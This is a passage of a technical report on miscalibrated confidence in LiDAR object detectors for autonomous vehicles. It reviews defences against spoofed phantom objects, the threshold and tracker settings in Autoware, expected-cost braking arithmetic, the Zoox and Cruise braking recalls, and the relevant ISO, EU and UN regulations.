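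On nine recordings from a real vehicle, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of the other points untouched. In a driving simulator, the undefended vehicle stopped for a phantom in every run, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard, there were no stops for phantoms and no crashes. MirrorGuard needs no training and takes 59 milliseconds per sweep on average on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a sensor that makes ten sweeps a second. But Bouferroum and colleagues did not study how weather affects it, and their method assumes an opaque mirror. It may not work for ordinary windows, where the sensor detects real objects through the glass as well as reflections in it.

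### Checking consistency over time

Real vehicles do not suddenly appear, so a detector's output should agree with the sensor's previous sweeps. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a method, 3D-TC2, that checks for this agreement. A network uses the previous sweeps to predict what should now occupy each cell of an overhead map. If the detector reports a car where most of the cells should be background, 3D-TC2 flags the car. The method caught more than 98% of false cars and could process 41 sweeps a second. It was much less reliable for pedestrians and cyclists, which the network classified much less accurately.

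Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points themselves, without using a detector's boxes. Their program estimates how each point from the last ten sweeps has moved, combines the results into a prediction of the current sweep, and overlays the new measurements. Any cluster of new points with no predicted points in it is suspicious. They tested this on nuScenes against 3D-TC2 and CARLO, an older physical check that looks for free space inside a supposed car and for laser points behind it:

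| Method | Falsified sweeps flagged | Genuine sweeps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 48–54% | 47–48% |
| 3D-TC2 | 46–99% | 16–21% |
| ADoPT | 85–98% | 5–9% |

The defence CARLO did hardly better than random guessing, although its developers had reported that it stopped about 94.5% of false cars. They had used a different dataset and sensor, so a defence's published success rate may not apply to another vehicle.

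ADoPT is clearly the best of the three, but at ten sweeps a second, even its lower false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. It also took 2.1 seconds to process a sweep. Cho and colleagues reduced this to 0.7 seconds by using fewer points, with some loss of accuracy, but 0.7 seconds is still too slow for driving.

Both teams tested only false objects that appear in a single sweep. A false object that persists acquires a history, and neither study shows whether its method would still detect it. Cho et al. suggest deleting suspicious points immediately so that they never enter the record of past sweeps. But this could also delete points from a real object that has just come into view, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. You et al. recommend that a vehicle prioritize avoiding a collision, since their check sometimes makes mistakes.

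### Comparing sensors and vehicles

A camera offers independent evidence because falsifying the LiDAR data does not change the image. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that falsified data that had fooled LiDAR-only systems could not disrupt systems that combined the two sensors.

ATLAS shows that adding a camera does not always stop a detector from reporting phantoms. LoGoNet, the camera-LiDAR detector it tested, reported 22% of the phantoms on average, compared with 19% for single-sweep CenterPoint. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses images to enrich the LiDAR features and does not check whether the two sensors agree. A strong LiDAR response can therefore produce a detection even if the camera shows an empty road. A cross-check would compare separate results from each sensor,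 as the radar check for spray does.

Hau and colleagues note that cross-checks rely on most of the sensors being trustworthy. Each sensor also has its own limitations. For example, a thermal camera can expose a phantom car because the car gives off no heat, but Bouferroum and colleagues point out that rain, dirt and warm surroundings make the camera less reliable.

Other vehicles could provide a second view. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compare a vehicle's point cloud with those of its neighbours, reasoning that an attacker can usually falsify only one vehicle's data at a time. In simulation, their method correctly identified each type of falsification they tried. Miroslav Pajic, one of Hallyburton's co-authors, makes the same case for sharing data in *WARNING*, a Duke University article about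 their research, but thinks trustworthy systems could take ten years or more. Sharing data helps only when another equipped vehicle can see the same stretch of road.

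## What does miscalibrated confidence mean for safety-critical use?

Several programs lie between a detector and a vehicle's brakes, and each can remove a false detection or make it look more certain. Commercial operators publish little about this software, but Autoware is open source and publicly documented, so a CenterPoint score is easier to trace through it.

### From score to brakes

The first step is a score threshold, which is 0.4 by default in Autoware Foundation's CenterPoint component. The component ignores every object that scores below the threshold, so later programs never receive a pedestrian box with a score of 0.39.

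The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links detections from successive sweeps into tracks and estimates each object's speed. In the tracker documented by Autoware, a track counts as confident after three measurements by default, for both cars and pedestrians. At ten sweeps a second, the third measurement comes 0.2 seconds after the first. The delay has little effect, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time.

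Other trackers can accept an object sooner. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker*, a component for designing and simulating such systems, normally confirms a track only after enough detections, but it does so immediately if the detection already has a known class. It treats a confirmed track as a physical object. CenterPoint gives every box a class, so if a developer passes those classes to the tracker, a single false box above the threshold would be enough to confirm an object that does not exist.

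The software then predicts where each object will go, a step that Autoware's *reference implementation* includes in object recognition. The planner uses these predictions to choose a path and a speed. If a falsely detected car appears to be moving into the vehicle's lane, braking is the correct response given the planner's information.

The confidence score can also affect the tracker after a detection passes the threshold. CodeScene (2026), a code-analysis service, reproduces parts of Autoware's tracker code. One version multiplies the detector's "existence_probability" by an assumed probability of true detection and uses the result to update the track's own probability of existing. For CenterPoint, "existence_probability" is only the confidence score. Another version has a switch that replaces the detector's value with a default, and in a note from August 2025 a developer mentions disabling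 trust in the value. According to its title, that change was meant to reduce lost tracks, so the developers were probably more worried about real objects with low scores than about phantoms.

### What a threshold gives up

A low threshold lets in more false objects, and a high one drops more real ones. Lee, Jung and Kim (2024), in *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding*, measured this for cars with PointPillars on KITTI. Converted to numbers per 1,000 labelled cars, their results are:

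| Threshold | Cars found | Cars missed | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 895 | 105 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 807 | 193 | 146 |
| 0.7 | 655 | 345 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 removes more than 90% of the false boxes but more than triples the number of missed cars. Mean AP stays between 77.3 and 77.5.

In the same figures, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 432 boxes, of which only 88 are correct. Boxes with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 were therefore right about 20% of the time, less than even the lowest score in that range. Boxes between 0.5 and 0.7 were right about 59% of the time, which roughly matches their scores. So this detector was overconfident at low scores, where a developer who wants to miss few cars would set the threshold.

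Choosing a confidence threshold is harder for distant and partly hidden objects. Many trackers discard low-scoring detections to avoid ghost tracks, but *RobMOT* (2024) points out that this fails where real objects score low and false positives score above the threshold. No single threshold can then separate real objects from false positives.

A high confidence threshold is especially likely to discard pedestrians because they return so few points. Suppose a partly hidden pedestrian scores 0.35 in ten successive sweeps. A threshold of 0.4 discards all ten boxes before they reach the tracker, even though ten weak detections in the same place may together be good evidence. A developer could avoid this by passing low-scoring boxes to the tracker and applying a stricter test to the resulting track.

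### When braking pays

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and hitting a missed obstacle costs 20, in whatever unit the developer uses for harm. If the probability that the obstacle exists is p, the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × 1, and the expected cost of driving on is p × 20. Braking is better when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21.

The vehicle should therefore brake for any detection with more than about a 4.8% chance of being real. When the probability is only slightly above this threshold, the object usually won't exist, but braking still does less harm on average than not braking.

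A developer can apply this limit directly to the score only if the score is calibrated. If the detector's scores minimise the plain two-class focal loss, an object with a 4.8% chance of being real scores about 0.25. A developer who treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.048 would make the vehicle brake for objects with as little as a 0.03% chance of being real, or about one in 3,500. If a detector's low scores are instead too low, so that boxes scoring 0.03 are real 10% of the time, the vehicle drives on when it should brake.

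If scores are calibrated, a threshold of t is right when a missed obstacle is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless stop. Autoware's default of 0.4 would imply that a missed obstacle is only 1.5 times as bad if that threshold alone decided whether to brake. It does not decide alone, because Autoware also maps occupied and hidden space directly from the LiDAR points, which remain when a box is dropped. However, a planner meant to account for unlikely dangers cannot use boxes that an earlier step has removed.

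If a missed car is 20 times as bad as a false detection, the lowest threshold in the PointPillars table is clearly the best. Its weighted error total is 105 × 20 + 490 = 2,590 per 1,000 cars, compared with 4,006 at a threshold of 0.5 and 6,940 at 0.7. The threshold of 0.5 becomes better only if a missed car is less than about four times as bad as a false detection. This is a simplification, since most missed cars are not in the vehicle's path and most false detections would not make it stop.

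The harm of missing a real object, relative to the harm of a needless stop, also changes with the driving situation. On an empty street at 20 km/h, a stop is nearly harmless, and a ratio of 200 would put the limit at 0.5%. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, hard braking is itself dangerous, and a ratio of 5 would put the limit at 17%. If the detector's probabilities are calibrated, a planner can apply both limits to the same output. Otherwise, it needs a separately tuned threshold for each situation.

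### False cars in the bushes

Lee and colleagues also describe false detections that made a test vehicle stop suddenly while it was driving itself. In clear weather, bushes along the right-hand side of a road in central Seoul returned many points in shapes that resembled vehicles, and PointPillars reported them as vehicles. The test vehicle's software then treated these false vehicles as changing into its lane.

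The bushes were real objects that the detector misclassified, so a radar check that only tests whether something is present might well have confirmed them. The software then inferred a movement that no bush could make. Small shifts in the boxes from one sweep to the next may have looked like sideways motion, though Lee and colleagues do not analyse this.

Their remedy is a threshold that varies with the distance d from the vehicle in metres:

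threshold = −0.00002d² − 0.0061d + 0.6828.

The confidence threshold is 0.68 right beside the vehicle, 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.41 at 40 metres, because real cars return many points and score high when nearby but score lower farther away. Beyond a maximum distance, the threshold is fixed at 0.6 to limit false positives. Although the title calls the method density-aware, the formula uses distance as a stand-in for density and does not count the points on an object. A half-hidden pedestrian 5 metres away would therefore face one of the strictest thresholds.

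In the example scene, the variable threshold removed the false vehicles in the bushes and kept the real ones in the left lane and ahead. It also removed false vehicles in example scenes with fog and heavy rain. These are single scenes, and Lee and colleagues do not report how often the vehicle stopped needlessly with and without the variable threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 might also have removed the false vehicles in the bushes.

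The measurements on KITTI do not favour the method:

| Detector | Recall, fixed 0.5 | Recall, variable | Precision, fixed 0.5 | Precision, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.813 |
| SECOND | 0.808 | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.823 |
| PointRCNN | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.815 |
| PV-RCNN | 0.969 | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.792 |

For three of the four detectors, the variable threshold lowered both recall and precision, so the detectors missed more cars and a larger share of their reported boxes was false. Lee and colleagues count this as an improvement because the gap between recall and precision shrank, from 0.040 to 0.027 for PointPillars. But a smaller gap is not useful in itself, and when errors are weighted as above, the PointPillars total rises from 4,006 to about 4,460 per 1,000 cars.

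A more direct approach would be to fit a recalibration function that uses distance as well as score. If near and far boxes with the same new score were equally likely to be correct, the developer could choose the threshold by weighing only the harm of missed objects against the harm of false detections. But bushes that score as high as real cars at the same distance would still pass the threshold.

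### Why repeated sightings may not help

Requiring several detections before confirming a track protects well against random errors. If a detector falsely reports a car at a given spot in 10% of sweeps, and each error is independent, the probability of five false reports in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Errors with a lasting cause tend to repeat from sweep to sweep. Suppose the 10% chance of error comes from a window that reflects a parked car on one approach in ten, and the reflection stays visible throughout that approach. The detector then reports the false car in all five sweeps or in none, so the chance of five false reports in a row is still 10%. Bushes and spray can also cause repeated errors, because bushes stay in place and spray follows the car that throws it up.

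Even when lasting errors are a small share of the total, they cause most long runs of false reports. If a detector has a 10% false-report rate in a single sweep, with nine percentage points from independent noise and one from a lasting cause, the chance of five false reports in a row is about 1%. That is a thousand times the chance if all the errors were independent.

A tracker that combines scores as if they were independent can also turn a moderately overconfident detector into a very overconfident track. Suppose the tracker starts from even odds and receives three detections with scores of 0.9. It takes each as odds of 9 to 1 and multiplies them to get 729 to 1, or 99.9%. The true probability depends on how often such detections are correct and on whether they share a cause:

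| What is true of the detections | Probability that the object exists |
|---|---|
| 90% are correct, errors independent | 99.9% |
| 70% are correct, errors independent | 92.7% |
| 90% are correct, one shared cause | 90% |
| 70% are correct, one shared cause | 70% |

Recalibration can help with the second row by lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7. It cannot fix the third row, where each score is already calibrated and the error comes from counting the same evidence three times. Developers therefore need to check tracks as well as detections, by measuring how many of the tracks that reach 99% certainty correspond to real objects.

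A false track may also last longer than the error that caused it. Autoware's tracker has a default lifetime of one second, to preserve real objects through short gaps in detection. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. Researchers' consistency checks for falsified data look for objects that appear abruptly, so they might miss a reflection or bush that comes into view gradually.

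### Official records of needless braking

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating sudden braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the summary that closed the case, found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles.

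Zoox told the regulator that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". That describes a wrong prediction, which can happen even when every detection is correct. Claims Journal (2025) reports that one of the faults occurred with a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, so a real person was there. Zoox's vehicles carry LiDAR and other sensors, but the NHTSA summary does not name a sensor or mention a phantom object.

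A recall by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, has a similar cause. According to Urgent Communications' *Entire Cruise robotaxi fleet recalled for unexpected braking*, the software in all 1,194 vehicles in Cruise's US fleet could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, so this case also involved a real road user.

The best-known complaints about "phantom braking" concern Tesla. The Robot Report describes a class-action lawsuit over unexpected braking by Tesla's Autopilot. A US judge allowed parts of the lawsuit to proceed in November 2024. Tesla's production cars rely on cameras, combined with radar in earlier models, and do not use LiDAR, so these complaints don't show how often LiDAR detectors cause needless stops.

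The Zoox collisions show that a needless stop can injure people, so such stops should not be treated as harmless. The collisions don't show how often LiDAR phantoms cause needless stops. Crash reports are a poor way to find out, because a vehicle that brakes for an empty road with nobody behind it causes no crash, and not every crash has to be reported. NHTSA's standing order on crashes did not require a report for one of the four Zoox collisions.

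### What standards and rules require

Three voluntary standards cover this kind of error. ISO 21448 deals with "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a LiDAR works as designed but the detector mistakes spray for a car. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the use of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Calibration results could be part of that evidence. All three standards mainly address how developers find hazards and justify the remaining risk, and they leave most numerical targets to the developer.

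*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its definition of operational safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards, including those caused by "false/missed detection" and by conditions such as fog and rain. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable circumstances.

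The regulation's original text requires a vehicle to detect objects and respond appropriately, change speed smoothly and predictably, and recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Those conditions include rain, snow and fog. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account available data on accidents and on the performance of competent, careful drivers. The requirements for the driving task do not mention confidence scores or calibration. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

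A vehicle could meet these requirements with badly calibrated scores if the rest of its software compensated for them, and a manufacturer with perfectly calibrated scores would still have to show that the vehicle drives safely. The requirement to recognise unsuitable conditions is the most closely related to calibration, because a confidence threshold chosen in clear weather can accept a larger share of wrong detections in rain. A vehicle that detects rain could use a different threshold or stop operating.

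The United Nations is close to completing global rules for driverless vehicles. In June 2026, its vehicle-standards forum approved a framework that sets common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement, and a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs.

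Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the global technical regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

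A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The global technical regulation also requires virtual, track and road testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Neither that summary nor NHTSA's list of the draft's contents mentions calibrated detector scores, although a short summary could leave out a technical clause.

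Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, describes the rules' approach as technology neutral. This is a good reason not to prescribe a calibration error for LiDAR detectors, since a vehicle might have no LiDAR or might not score individual objects. A regulator could still ask for the same evidence in general terms. If a manufacturer's safety case treats a number as the probability of an event, the manufacturer should have to show that the number matches how often the event occurs.

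### Can the rest of the system make up for it?

One argument against worrying about calibration is that a threshold works without it, because only the order of the scores matters. Suppose detections that score 0.25 are real 5% of the time. A developer who finds through testing that 0.25 is the best threshold makes the same decisions as one who recalibrates the scores and sets the threshold at 0.05.

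Redundancy strengthens this case. A false detection in the LiDAR data has to get through the tracker and, in many vehicles, a comparison with cameras and radar before it affects the brakes. Tests of the whole vehicle measure needless stops and collisions directly, which D-ECE cannot do because it counts a false car behind a fence the same as one in the lane ahead.

The argument about thresholds is correct for one decision under fixed conditions. It is weaker when the consequences of an error vary with speed and traffic, because the developer then needs many tuned thresholds. It is also weaker when the weather changes how often a given score is correct. Recalibration does not fully solve this second problem, because the calibration error that remains after it also grows on corrupted data.

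Calibration matters most where software combines the score with other evidence. *Query2Uncertainty* notes that uncertainty estimates can help trackers and connected vehicles merge information from several sources, and it also warns about miscalibrated confidences, including those sent to other road users' systems. Suppose a LiDAR detector assigns a probability of 0.95 to a car being present and an independent camera detector assigns 0.2. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 19 × 0.25, or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. If the LiDAR score should have been 0.7, the combined probability is only 37%. A planner that brakes gently above 5% and hard above 50% would then brake hard when it should have braked gently, because the LiDAR score was overconfident.

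So redundancy can compensate for a miscalibrated detector if a tested rule lets each sensor confirm or reject a detection. Redundancy protects less well if the software multiplies the sensors' scores as probabilities. The Autoware tracker code suggests that real driving software does multiply scores this way, at least in some versions.

Whole-vehicle testing also requires a lot of driving to measure rare events. A developer needs about 300,000 kilometres without any needless hard braking to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 100,000 kilometres. A change to the detector could make some of that evidence out of date. Detector tests give results much sooner, because each kilometre contains thousands of detections, and they can identify the component that needs fixing. However, only whole-vehicle tests can show that the vehicle is safe enough to use.

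Outsiders cannot easily judge how much calibration matters in vehicles now on the road. Zoox gave NHTSA data on its vehicles' hard braking, but the published summary does not include detector scores, thresholds or the number of needless stops that caused no collision. The EU's original rules require a vehicle to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and, where appropriate, the reason for it. The listed data include the time, position and software version, but not the score of the object that made the vehicle brake.
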